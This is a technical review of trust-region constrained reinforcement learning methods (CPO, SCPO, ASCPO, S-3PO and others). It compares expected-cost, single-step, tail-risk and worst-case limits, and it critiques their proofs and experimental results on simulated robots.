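# Trust-region reinforcement learning with limits on single-step, tail and worst-case cost

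## Constrained policy optimization and what an expected-cost limit allows

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm or expense under a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains only on a reward, so it favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if that behaviour causes damage. A designer can subtract a penalty for damage from the reward, but then has to guess how large the penalty should be. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. The robot ran up massive costs with a penalty weight of 1, while a weight of 5 led it to avoid the costs but never learn to earn any reward.

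Constrained policy optimization (CPO) takes the cost limit as an input. It changes the robot's behaviour in small steps, choosing each step for the highest predicted reward while keeping the average cost under the limit. Some later methods keep the small steps but limit something else, such as the highest cost at any single moment of an episode or the average cost of the worst episodes. Readers need CPO's definitions to understand why.

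### States, costs and policies

The usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step t, the agent (the program that acts) observes a state s, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives two numbers, a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ. In CPO's experiments, the basic cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task, over steps t = 0, 1, …, H, where H is the episode length.

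A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. For every state it gives a probability for each possible action, and in practice it is usually a neural network whose weights change during training. Adding up the costs of one episode gives the cost return,

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less (γ = 1 gives the plain sum). Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so C differs from one episode to the next. Write μ(π) for its average under policy π, and J(π) for the average of the reward return, which is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The standard CMDP problem is then

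maximize J(π) subject to μ(π) ≤ ℓ.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven kinds of constraint and count the expected-cost limit among the most popular. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call it a common approach. Part of its appeal is that cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the tools for predicting one also work for the other.

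CPO uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average at that state. If a policy's expected further cost from some state is 3, and braking there lowers it to 2, then braking has a cost advantage of −1, where negative is better. Aᴿ(s, a) denotes the reward advantage and Aᶜ(s, a) denotes the cost advantage.

The other idea is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over actions, it is the sum of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions, which is zero when the two are identical. If a policy used to choose between two actions with equal probability and now chooses them 57% and 43% of the time, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.01.

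### The update and its guarantee

Suppose training has reached policy πₖ. The agent has a batch of episodes from πₖ and must pick a new policy without having run it. CPO therefore works with surrogates, estimates of the new policy's reward and cost made from the old policy's data:

L(π) = J(πₖ) + E[Aᴿ(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Lᶜ(π) = μ(πₖ) + E[Aᶜ(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

E stands for an average, over states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take in them. The weak point is the states. A new policy will end up in places where the old one seldom went, and the surrogates take no account of that. CPO keeps the error small by keeping the new policy close. Its update is

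πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes L(π), subject to Lᶜ(π) ≤ ℓ and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ,

where D is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the old policy's states. The policies within the radius δ make up the trust region.

Since Lᶜ is only an estimate, the new policy's true expected cost can still exceed ℓ. Achiam and colleagues prove how far:

μ(πₖ₊₁) ≤ ℓ + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. An expression of the same form, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages, bounds how much reward a single update can lose.

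The bound is loose at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If no step costs more than 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below roughly 0.07. Cutting the trust region's radius to a quarter only halves the possible overshoot. The proof also assumes that the averages and advantages are known exactly, whereas a training run estimates them from samples. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out this omission in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, both for CPO's bound and for their own extension of it. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that in theory has no overshoot, because it penalizes every departure from the old policy. Its steps become very small when γ is close to 1, so they gave up the stricter guarantee in CPO to learn at a useful speed.

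CPO's implementation adds two corrections that most of its successors reuse. The first is a backtracking line search. For large neural networks, CPO computes each update from linear approximations to reward and cost, so the proposed step may violate the cost limit or the trust region. The line search shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both. The second correction is a recovery step, which only lowers cost and ignores reward. CPO takes it when no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, typically after an earlier bad step.

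In experiments with CPO, the expected cost settled almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot, a point mass, and stayed approximately within it for the harder four-legged and humanoid robots. Most of these tasks left some margin for error by applying the limit to the cost plus the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless place CPO among the methods that generally do not guarantee staying within the limit throughout learning.

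The main alternative to CPO is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training, raising it while μ(π) exceeds ℓ and lowering it while μ(π) is below ℓ. This method is guaranteed to meet the limit only once training has converged, whereas CPO computes a new weight at every update.

### Two policies with the same expected cost

An algorithm that holds average cost exactly at ℓ satisfies the constraint, but cost can still vary widely between episodes. Kim and Oh (2023) make this basic objection in *TRC* by comparing two policies on a system that fails above a certain cost. The policies' cost returns follow normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads. Both policies therefore satisfy the same expected-cost limit, but if the mean is 20 and the system fails above 30, a standard deviation of 2 gives about one failure in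 3.5 million episodes, while a standard deviation of 10 gives about one in six.

An expected-cost limit can treat frequent small costs and rare large ones as equivalent. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 at exactly one step of every episode, while policy B has no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 10 at each of ten steps in the other 1%, for a total of 100. A might be a delivery robot that scuffs a wall on every trip, and B one that usually does no damage but crashes into a shop display on one trip in a hundred. Without discounting, A's expected cost is 1 and B's is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Both satisfy the limit ℓ = 1, so if B earned slightly more reward, it would be the better solution to the CMDP.

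If costs are never negative, a limit of ℓ on expected cost also limits the tail. At most a fraction ℓ/x of episodes can have a cost of x or more, and the worst fraction α of episodes can have an average cost of at most ℓ/α. Policy B reaches both bounds, so no policy with an expected cost of 1 has a higher average cost over its worst 1% of episodes.

One way to be stricter is to limit single steps. A state-wise limit requires cₜ ≤ w at every step, so with w = 1 policy A complies and B fails in one episode out of a hundred. Such a limit also caps the total, since steps of at most w cannot add up to more than w(1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). The reverse does not hold, because a budget of 10 per episode covers ten knocks of 1 or one knock of 10. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, want the protection of a state-wise limit but place their constraint on an average,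 the expected highest cost:

E[maxₜ cₜ] ≤ w

A's highest cost is 1 in every episode. B's is 10 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.1. By this measure B is ten times safer than A, and a limit of w = 0.5 would exclude A, which scuffs walls, but admit B, which wrecks the display. The formula takes the highest cost within each episode but then averages it across episodes, so a rare disaster still has little effect on the result. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding k times the variance of the highest cost. With k = 1, A still scores 1 and B scores 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09, which is enough to reverse the order.

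A limit can instead apply to the share of bad episodes:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ α

Equivalently, the value at risk (VaR) must be at most ℓ, where VaR is the smallest total that C exceeds with probability at most α. Tangri and Calliess build their method, Canary, on this limit. The limit controls how often episodes go over budget, but not by how much. B just passes at ℓ = 1 and α = 1%. Its VaR is 0, compared with 1 for A, and would still be 0 if each bad episode cost a million. A probability limit and an expected-cost limit do not imply each other. If B's costs were a hundred times larger, its expected cost would be 100, but still only 1% of its episodes would be bad.

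Conditional value at risk (CVaR) brings in severity. It is the average cost return over the worst fraction α of episodes, and the limit reads

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α } ≤ ℓ

The number η is a trial threshold, and VaR is one of the values of η that give the minimum. For B at α = 1%, any η from 0 to 100 gives η + (100 − η) = 100, the cost of a bad episode. For A, the minimum is 1. B's CVaR is therefore a hundred times A's, whereas its expected highest cost was a tenth of A's. CVaR is never below VaR or the mean, so a policy that keeps it under ℓ also meets the probability limit and the expected-cost limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an inventory-control example in which a CVaR limit on stockout penalties keeps losses down during a rare surge in demand.

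All of these quantities assume that the environment in use behaves like the one in training. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, drop that assumption. They take a whole set 𝒫 of plausible environments, each with its own probabilities for what follows an action, and require the limit to hold in the worst of them. Stated for a cost, the condition is

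max over p in 𝒫 of E[C under p] ≤ ℓ

If B's bad trips come from wet floors, which are present in 1% of training episodes and up to 3% of episodes in real buildings, B's worst-case expected cost is 3, while A's stays at 1. This worst-case cost is still an average over episodes, and the margin protects only against environments that the designer thought to include.

An expected-cost limit suits costs that add up over many episodes, such as electricity and wear, because the average determines the total. A designer can also choose the cost so that limiting the average gives a stronger guarantee. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, then the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues show. Setting ℓ = 0.01 therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%. But this limit is overcautious, because an episode with fifty unsafe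 steps counts fifty times. If every unsafe episode had fifty such steps, the limit would allow only 0.02% of episodes to be unsafe.

Assigning a cost of 1 only to episodes whose original total cost exceeds the budget avoids this and makes the expected-cost limit identical to the probability limit. CPO can then run almost unchanged, but it has few episodes with any cost to learn from. If 1% of episodes exceed the budget, a batch of 200 contains two on average. Tangri and Calliess blame this scarcity for unstable training under strict limits, and it is the practical reason for building separate algorithms instead of redefining the cost.

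*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) limits the mean of C plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which equals CVaR when C is normally distributed. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the expected-cost limit but changes the policy update. In the table, M is the highest single-step cost in an episode, and z is a positive number that grows as α shrinks.

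| Method | Source | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Achiam and colleagues | E[C] ≤ ℓ |
| CVPO | *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | E[C] ≤ ℓ, with a different update |
| SCPO | Zhao and colleagues | E[M] ≤ w |
| ASCPO | Zhao and colleagues | E[M] + k · Var[M] ≤ w |
| TRC | Kim and Oh | CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ, computed as if C followed a bell curve |
| SDAC | Kim and colleagues | E[C] + z · (standard deviation of C) ≤ ℓ |
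| Canary | Tangri and Calliess | P(C > ℓ) ≤ α, through a stricter condition on mean and variance |
| RCPO | Sun and colleagues | E[C] ≤ ℓ in every environment in 𝒫 |

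## Limiting the highest single-step cost in an episode

A robot can fail in a single step, for example by letting go of a glass before the glass is on a stable surface, even if it acts safely otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give this example to motivate state-wise limits, and they designed State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) for such tasks. SCPO keeps most of CPO's method but limits the expected highest single-step cost in an episode instead of the expected total cost.

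They begin with a separate constraint for each step, E[cₜ] ≤ w for t = 0, 1, …, H, and argue that this problem is intractable. Even if reward and cost were linear in the policy's parameters, the running time of the fastest known algorithm would grow roughly as (n + H)^2.37, where n is the number of parameters. This argument is weak by itself, because for a policy with 10,000 parameters, roughly the size of the networks in their experiments, 1,000 extra constraints would lengthen the computation by only about a quarter.

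Scarce data is probably the bigger obstacle. A batch in the experiments contains 30,000 steps and an episode can last 1,000, so a batch may hold as few as 30 episodes, which give only 30 observations of the cost at any given step. That is too few to estimate a rare cost well, and the update would need a thousand such estimates at once.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

CPO's surrogates predict sums, because an advantage measures how an action changes a total that builds up over the episode. A maximum does not build up in this way. SCPO therefore keeps a running record Mₜ of the highest cost before step t, starting from M₀ = 0, and replaces the cost of each step with the amount by which it raises the record:

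Dₜ = max(cₜ − Mₜ, 0)

Suppose a robot crosses rough ground in five steps, and the cost of each step is the size of the jolt it receives. The last two columns show the sum of the increments and the sum of the costs from the current step to the end.

| Step t | Cost cₜ | Record Mₜ | Increment Dₜ | Remaining increments | Remaining costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
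| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The increments add up to 2 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 5, the highest cost in the episode. This works for any sequence of non-negative costs. Each increment is the new record minus the old one, so the intermediate records cancel and only the final record M remains.

The sum has to be undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, an increment at step 700 would be scaled to less than a thousandth of its size, so a crash late in the episode would barely affect the sum. SCPO still discounts the reward.

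The state also has to include the record, Mₜ. The jolt of 4 at step 4 adds nothing because the robot has already had one of 5, but it would have added 2 if the earlier maximum had been 2. Two robots with the same position and speed can therefore face different future increments, and without Mₜ neither the policy nor the critic (the network that predicts future increments) could distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues call the enlarged problem a Maximum Markov decision process.

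Once a cost has occurred, further costs of the same size or smaller don't raise the episode's maximum. After a jolt of 5, for example, the robot can take any number of further jolts up to 5 without affecting the constraint. SCPO is therefore a poor fit for limiting wear, where repeated small costs matter, and a better fit for tasks that a single large cost would ruin.

### What the limit covers

Zhao and colleagues present the limit on the expected maximum, E[M] ≤ w, as a rewriting of their original problem, but it is stricter than a limit on each step's expected cost. For example, suppose a corridor has ten positions, a box stands at a random one in each episode, and the robot always hits it, at a cost of 1. The expected cost at each position is 0.1, so the robot satisfies a limit of w = 0.1 on each step's expected cost. But its highest cost is 1 in every episode, so the expected maximum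 is ten times the limit.

The limit is weaker than a guarantee for every episode, since w = 0.1 still allows delivery robot B despite its rare crashes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible after training, and they later developed ASCPO to bound the highest cost with high probability. The three versions are equivalent only when w = 0, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are always zero.

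### The bound and its safety margin

Write m(π) for the expected highest cost under policy π, and Aᴰ for the advantage computed from increments. The surrogate for a new policy π is

Lᴹ(π) = m(πₖ) + the sum over t = 0, …, H of E[Aᴰ(sₜ, a)]

where, as in CPO, the states come from the old policy πₖ and the actions from the new one. Theorem 1 in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds the resulting error:

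m(π) ≤ Lᴹ(π) + 2(H + 1)ε · the sum over t = 0, …, H of E[TV(sₜ)]

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average increment advantage. TV(s), the total variation between the two policies at state s, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. For the policy that moves from equal odds to 57% and 43%, TV is 0.07. The factor H + 1 appears because a different action at one step can change the state at every later step.

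SCPO replaces total variation with KL divergence, which its trust region already limits, and builds the possible error into the constraint:

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes L(π), subject to KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ and Lᴹ(π) + 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2) ≤ w

Here KL denotes the divergence, since D now denotes an increment. By Proposition 1, any policy that solves this problem satisfies m(πₖ₊₁) ≤ w. In theory, this improves on CPO, whose theorem allows each update to exceed the limit by a known amount. SCPO requires that amount as a safety margin in advance.

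The margin is very large at the experiments' settings. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, δ = 0.02 and an ε of 0.01, it is 2 × 1,001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 2.0. But when Zhao and colleagues plotted the bound against the true expected highest cost for a point robot among eight hazards, the two differed by only about 0.001. The true values ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, so a margin of 2 would have been at least forty times the true value.

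For the formula to give a margin of 0.001, ε would have to be about 0.000005. A value that small is hard to believe because ε is a maximum over all states, including those where one action decides whether the robot enters a hazard. The pseudocode includes the full margin, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they estimated ε. In the same plot, the estimated bound overlaps the true values early in training, which they attribute to approximation errors. The small gap is therefore good evidence that the surrogate predicts well, but it does little to show that the theoretical bound is tight.

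The rewards in the experiments also suggest that the margin was small in practice. Zhao and colleagues set w = 0. With a margin of 2, almost no policy in the trust region could have met the constraint. Nearly every update would then have been a recovery step, which ignores reward. But SCPO's robots learned to reach their goals about as well as the others.

The backtracking line search applies a looser test than Proposition 1 requires. If the current policy already exceeds the limit once the margin is added, the line search accepts any step that does not raise the predicted highest cost. These experiments set the limit w to 0, and neither the highest cost nor the margin can be negative, so the policy always met this condition and the line search only had to keep the predicted highest cost from rising.

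### A gap in the proof

The proof of Proposition 1 omits a factor of √(H + 1) when it moves from total variation (TV) to KL divergence. At any one state, TV is at most √(KL/2), and the same relation holds between averages over many states. But the theorem sums TV over all H + 1 steps, and for sums the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality introduces the extra factor.

The inequality in the proof fails for a policy that makes the 57–43 shift at each of 1,001 steps. Its total variation adds up to about 70 and its KL divergence to about 9.8, so the inequality would require 70 to be less than √(9.8/2), or about 2.2. Multiplying the right-hand side by √1,001, or about 31.6, raises it to just over 70, and the inequality then holds.

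Including the factor would raise the example's margin from 2 to 63, which would be pointless because the surrogate's error cannot exceed 2(H + 1)ε, or about 20, however far the new policy is from the old one.

A different argument can still justify the original margin. It compares the probabilities of whole episodes under the two policies instead of adding up differences step by step. It requires δ to limit the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, summed over the episode. CPO's δ limits the average per step, so the sum can be a thousand times larger, and then the argument gives a bound no better than the ceiling of 20.

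SCPO's formula, read literally, limits the sum. That would make its policy changes about 30 times smaller than those of CPO at the same δ, yet the two methods learned at similar speeds with δ = 0.02. SCPO's implementation probably limits the average, so Proposition 1 would not cover it.

Proposition 2, on reward, has a simpler mistake. It states that one update can reduce reward by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ), with ε now computed from reward advantages. But the inequality from which Zhao and colleagues derive this limit has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, as does CPO's bound. At γ = 0.99, the stated limit is too small by a factor of 100.

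SCPO may still perform well, since worst-case bounds of this kind are usually far larger than the actual errors. Its update is a sensible way to reduce the highest cost, but the case for using it has to come from experiments.

### Results with a limit of zero

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 14 simulated test suites, in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding one, four or eight obstacles. Reaching the goal ends the episode. The five robots are a point mass, a three-link swimmer, a flying drone, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. The obstacles are either hazards, which the robot can enter at a cost equal to how deep it goes, or pillars, which cost 1 for each step of contact.

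The experiments compared SCPO with eight other methods. One was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which has no cost limit. Five others, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, apply a cost limit during the policy update. The remaining two train a separate safety layer that corrects the policy's actions. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training for selected suites. In the table, "Safety layer" refers to TRPO-SL, the simpler of the two correcting methods.

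| Suite | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.294 | 0.868 | 0.143 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.481 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 1.526 | 0.259 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 0.309 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.042 |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 4.127 | 0.033 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.986 | 0.055 |

SCPO had the lowest episode cost in 12 of the 14 suites. The safety layer did better in the other two, both drone suites, but failed badly on the swimmer and the ant. SCPO also had the lowest cost rate (the average cost per step over the whole of training) in all 14. Its rewards were mostly close to those of the other methods, but were noticeably lower in the hardest pillar task, at 2.42 against CPO's 2.64. Its computing time was nearly the same as CPO's.

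No method met the limit of 0 exactly. SCPO's robot averaged about one step of contact per 250 episodes with one pillar, and about one per four episodes with eight pillars. These figures are totals and the cost rate is an average, so neither measures the highest single-step cost, which is what SCPO limits. Zhao and colleagues plot that cost only for SCPO, so readers cannot see how much lower it is than under CPO.

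In a further experiment with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that the humanoid took longer routes around the hazards, so small costs could add up over more steps in each episode. For example, a detour of 800 steps at 0.002 per step has a total cost of 1.6, while a direct route of 300 steps at 0.004 per step has a total cost of 1.2. A designer who cares about total cost would prefer the direct route, but SCPO's limit gives no reason to choose it.

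Each result is an average of only two training runs, and at least one did not replicate well. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), a group that includes some of SCPO's designers, reran SCPO on the swimmer with one hazard, using nominally the same task and settings. SCPO's episode cost was 0.392, compared with 0.074 in the original experiments, and no better than unconstrained TRPO's 0.384. For the ant with one hazard, SCPO's cost was 0.238 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.217, although the ant had only a fifth as much training as in the original study. SCPO kept a clear lead over CPO with the point robot, but its advantage on more complex bodies is less certain than the original results suggest.

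### Predicting costs from mostly zero targets

SCPO's critic learns from the remaining increments in each episode. In the five-step example, its targets are 5, 3, 3, 0 and 0, while an ordinary cost critic would learn from 14, 12, 12, 7 and 4. SCPO's targets fall in steps and stay at zero after the highest-cost step. If that step is number 100 in a 1,000-step episode, about 90% of the targets are zero. A network trained on such data can achieve a small average error by predicting zero nearly everywhere, but it then fails to identify the rare states where a new maximum is likely.

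Zhao and colleagues respond by sub-sampling the critic's training targets. They discard zero targets at random until there are as many zero as non-zero targets. In their test on the drone with eight hazards, the drone earned more reward with sub-sampling than without it, and its cost settled near zero only with sub-sampling. Repeating the non-zero targets instead gave no promising results. SCPO's success on this task thus depends on how its designers trained the critic as well as on what the constraint limits.

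Sub-sampling can bias the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic makes the same prediction for two groups of states, and 1% of their targets are 4 and the rest are 0. The correct prediction is 0.04, but after sub-sampling, half the targets are 4 and the critic will predict 2. Part of this error cancels in the advantage, which depends on the difference between predictions at successive states, but not where a robot moves from states with few costs to states with many.

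A safer policy makes the problem worse because it produces fewer costs to learn from. As violations become rarer, predictions of danger become less accurate, and the policy can become less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Sparse rewards do not cause the same trouble in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that gets better at earning reward also sees more of it.

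Their proof concerns a simpler prediction, F = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is close to 1 just before a violation and close to 0 when the violation is far off. If one estimates F from K sampled episodes, the average relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. Yang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy increases σ as well as μ. With γ = 0.99, K = 100, μ = 100 and σ = 50, the bound is 0.74. If a safer policy doubles both μ and σ, the bound rises to 7.6.

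This upper bound is loose, and its growth does not prove that the error grows. Its second term stays the same however many episodes one samples, even though the estimate would converge to the correct value. The experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 14 tasks with and without a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main policy. They pooled the data from both policies and reweighted it to correct for the difference between them.

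Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks, and cost continued to spike late in training. The second policy increased that share about tenfold in most tasks. Prediction errors fell in the four tasks where they were measured. The average number of unsafe steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09 for a point robot travelling to a goal, and from 2.23 to 0.33 for a hopping robot. In a pushing task it fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

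Yang and colleagues extend their argument to critics that predict total cost, but they did not test SCPO. SCPO's critic should be at least as exposed to the problem, because it has at least as many zero targets as an ordinary critic trained on the same episodes. An ordinary critic's target is nonzero whenever any cost lies ahead, but SCPO's is nonzero only if one of those costs sets a new maximum, and many do not.

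### Avoiding violations during training

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the underlying difficulty as learning a safe policy without enough data on the dangerous region or a prior model of it. Yang and colleagues' second policy collects this data by crashing on purpose, which is acceptable only in a simulator. An agent with a model of the robot and its surroundings can learn what dangerous actions would have led to without actually crashing.

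In Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO), Sun and colleagues limit the highest single-step cost in an episode. They begin with a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. A policy trained with only a filter never encounters danger, so it doesn't learn to avoid it and may fail once the filter is removed. S-3PO therefore penalizes the policy for the harm that the filter prevented.

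The filter uses a safety index φ, which combines the distance to an obstacle with how quickly the robot is approaching it. Values of zero or below count as safe. At each step the policy proposes an action a, and a simulator predicts the next state. If φ would be too high there, the filter substitutes the closest action a* that keeps φ at or below zero or, if φ is already positive, brings it down by a set amount. The policy then incurs an "imaginary cost":

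Δφ = φ(next state after a) − φ(next state after a*)

If the proposed action would have led to φ = 0.3 and the substitute leads to φ = −0.1, the imaginary cost is 0.4, even though the robot was never in danger. When the filter doesn't change an action, the cost is zero. S-3PO applies SCPO's update to the highest imaginary cost in each episode, with a limit of 0. Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy has no imaginary cost in an episode with the filter, it will follow the same path without the filter and remain safe. The proof does not cover a policy with a small but nonzero imaginary cost, because the two paths can diverge once the filter has changed a single action.

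S-3PO keeps the zeros in the staircase targets and gives extra weight to prediction errors where the critic's estimate rises above the previous target, since the remaining increments can never increase during an episode. In a test of six values for this weight, using the point robot among four hazards, larger values led to lower cost rates.

The simulator can be a black box, so nobody has to write down its equations, and the robot does not need it after training. However, Sun and colleagues assume that the simulator matches the real system exactly and that motion is deterministic. For the filter's own guarantee, they also assume that the robot can produce any required acceleration or turn within its limits, that time steps are vanishingly short, and that at most one obstacle poses a threat at a time.

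Under these conditions, S-3PO's average episode cost in the last round of training was zero in all six tasks with the point robot. The filter intervened at about 3% of steps in the task with one hazard, compared with 27% when it was applied to an ordinary TRPO policy. Legged robots were harder, though S-3PO also reached zero with the ant. An ant trained with TRPO had an average cost of 0.35 with the same filter, so the filter alone cannot explain S-3PO's result. With the walker, S-3PO's cost was 0.27 even with the filter on, while SCPO's was 0.14 with no filter.

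Sun and colleagues also tested the trained policies with the filter off. With the point robot, S-3PO's cost was 0.015 among eight pillars, compared with 0.259 for SCPO, but 0.171 among eight hazards, compared with 0.070 for SCPO. S-3PO also usually earned less reward. It earned 2.03 in the eight-pillar task, compared with SCPO's 2.42, and 2.20 with the ant, compared with SCPO's 2.63.

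## Bounding the highest cost with high probability

SCPO's limit applies to an average, so a robot can satisfy it and still do serious damage in a few episodes. A designer can guard against this by limiting the variation between episodes as well as the average. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for rewards, and the same group also applied it to the highest single-step cost.

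### A lower bound on reward

Absolute Policy Optimization (APO) has no cost limit. It keeps TRPO's small steps but changes the objective from the average reward return J(π) to

J(π) − k · V(π)

where V(π) is the variance of the reward return between episodes and k is a number that the designer chooses. With k = 0, this is TRPO's objective. With a larger k, a policy has to earn more on average to make up for unpredictable results. Zhao and colleagues call the expression a lower probability bound, because only a limited fraction of episodes can earn less. If a policy earns 100 on average with a variance of 4, and k is 7, the bound is 72, and at most 0.5% of episodes can fall below it.

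Like CPO, APO uses a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues argue that the surrogate never exceeds the new policy's true bound and equals it if the policy stays the same. Under those two conditions, an update cannot lower the bound. Keeping the current policy is always an option, so the best available policy must have a surrogate value at least as high as the current bound, and its true bound is at least as high as that surrogate value.

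They tested APO on 62 Atari games against TRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). PPO discourages large updates with less computation than a trust region needs, and A2C is an older method that does not discourage them. APO had the highest average reward at the end of training in 29 games, PPO in 17, TRPO in 12 and A2C in 3, with one tie. Judged by their worst episodes, APO did best in 27 games and PPO in 20. On 12 simulated robot tasks, APO did best in nine on each measure.

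Penalizing variance therefore seems to help training in general. The evidence that it protects the worst episodes is weaker, since APO's lead over PPO in the Atari games was smaller for worst episodes than for average reward. A moderate k worked best on the Atari game Riverraid, and Zhao and colleagues explain that a very large k makes the method too cautious.

### A limit on mean plus variance

Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO) maximizes average reward subject to

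m(π) + k · v(π) ≤ w

where m(π) and v(π) are the mean and variance of M, the highest single-step cost in an episode. As in SCPO, a running record of the highest cost so far turns M into a sum that the method can predict. Carnegie Mellon University's *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* presents SCPO as a method for safety in expectation and ASCPO as a further step, toward safety with high probability.

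In the experiments, k is 7. Delivery robot B, which rarely crashes, then has a value of 0.1 + 7 × 0.99, or about 7.0, while robot A, which scuffs walls, still has a value of 1.

The link between this constraint and a probability is Cantelli's inequality. For any random quantity with mean m and variance v, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

v / (v + t²)

ASCPO leaves a margin of t = k · v between the mean and the limit. Substituting this gives v / (v + k²v²), which simplifies to 1 / (k²v + 1). At least a fraction 1 − 1/(k²v + 1) of episodes therefore stay within the limit. Since v differs from policy to policy, ASCPO's designers replace it with ψ, the smallest variance that any policy has, and obtain one figure for all policies:

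confidence = 1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

The result depends heavily on ψ:

| Smallest variance ψ | Confidence at k = 7 | k needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 13.8 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 43.6 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 138 |

### Why safer policies get a weaker certificate

A policy that reliably avoids danger has almost the same highest cost in every episode, so the variance of that cost is close to zero and the formula gives a confidence close to zero. The designers assume that ψ is above zero, but if even one policy always avoids cost, perhaps by standing still, both ψ and the confidence are zero.

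ASCPO's results illustrate the problem. On a task with a three-link swimmer and one hazard, the trained policy's average episode cost rounded to 0.0000, so the average highest cost must be below 0.00005. If no single step costs more than 1, the variance is also below 0.00005. The certified confidence at k = 7 is then at most about 0.2%, so the guarantee does not explain why the swimmer was so safe.

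The constraint can also allow policies that often exceed the limit. Suppose the highest cost is 0.2 in half of all episodes and 0 in the other half. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, so with k = 7 the constrained quantity is 0.17. The policy satisfies a limit of w = 0.18, yet half of its episodes exceed that limit.

Using the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem. If the margin is z standard deviations, the variance cancels out and Cantelli's inequality gives a violation probability of at most 1 / (z² + 1). Every policy that satisfies the constraint then stays within the limit with probability at least 98% for z = 7, or 95% for z = 4.4. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the constrained quantity at z = 4.4 is 0.54 and the policy correctly fails the limit of 0.18. The margin still shrinks as a policy becomes more predictable, but in proportion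 to the standard deviation rather than its square.

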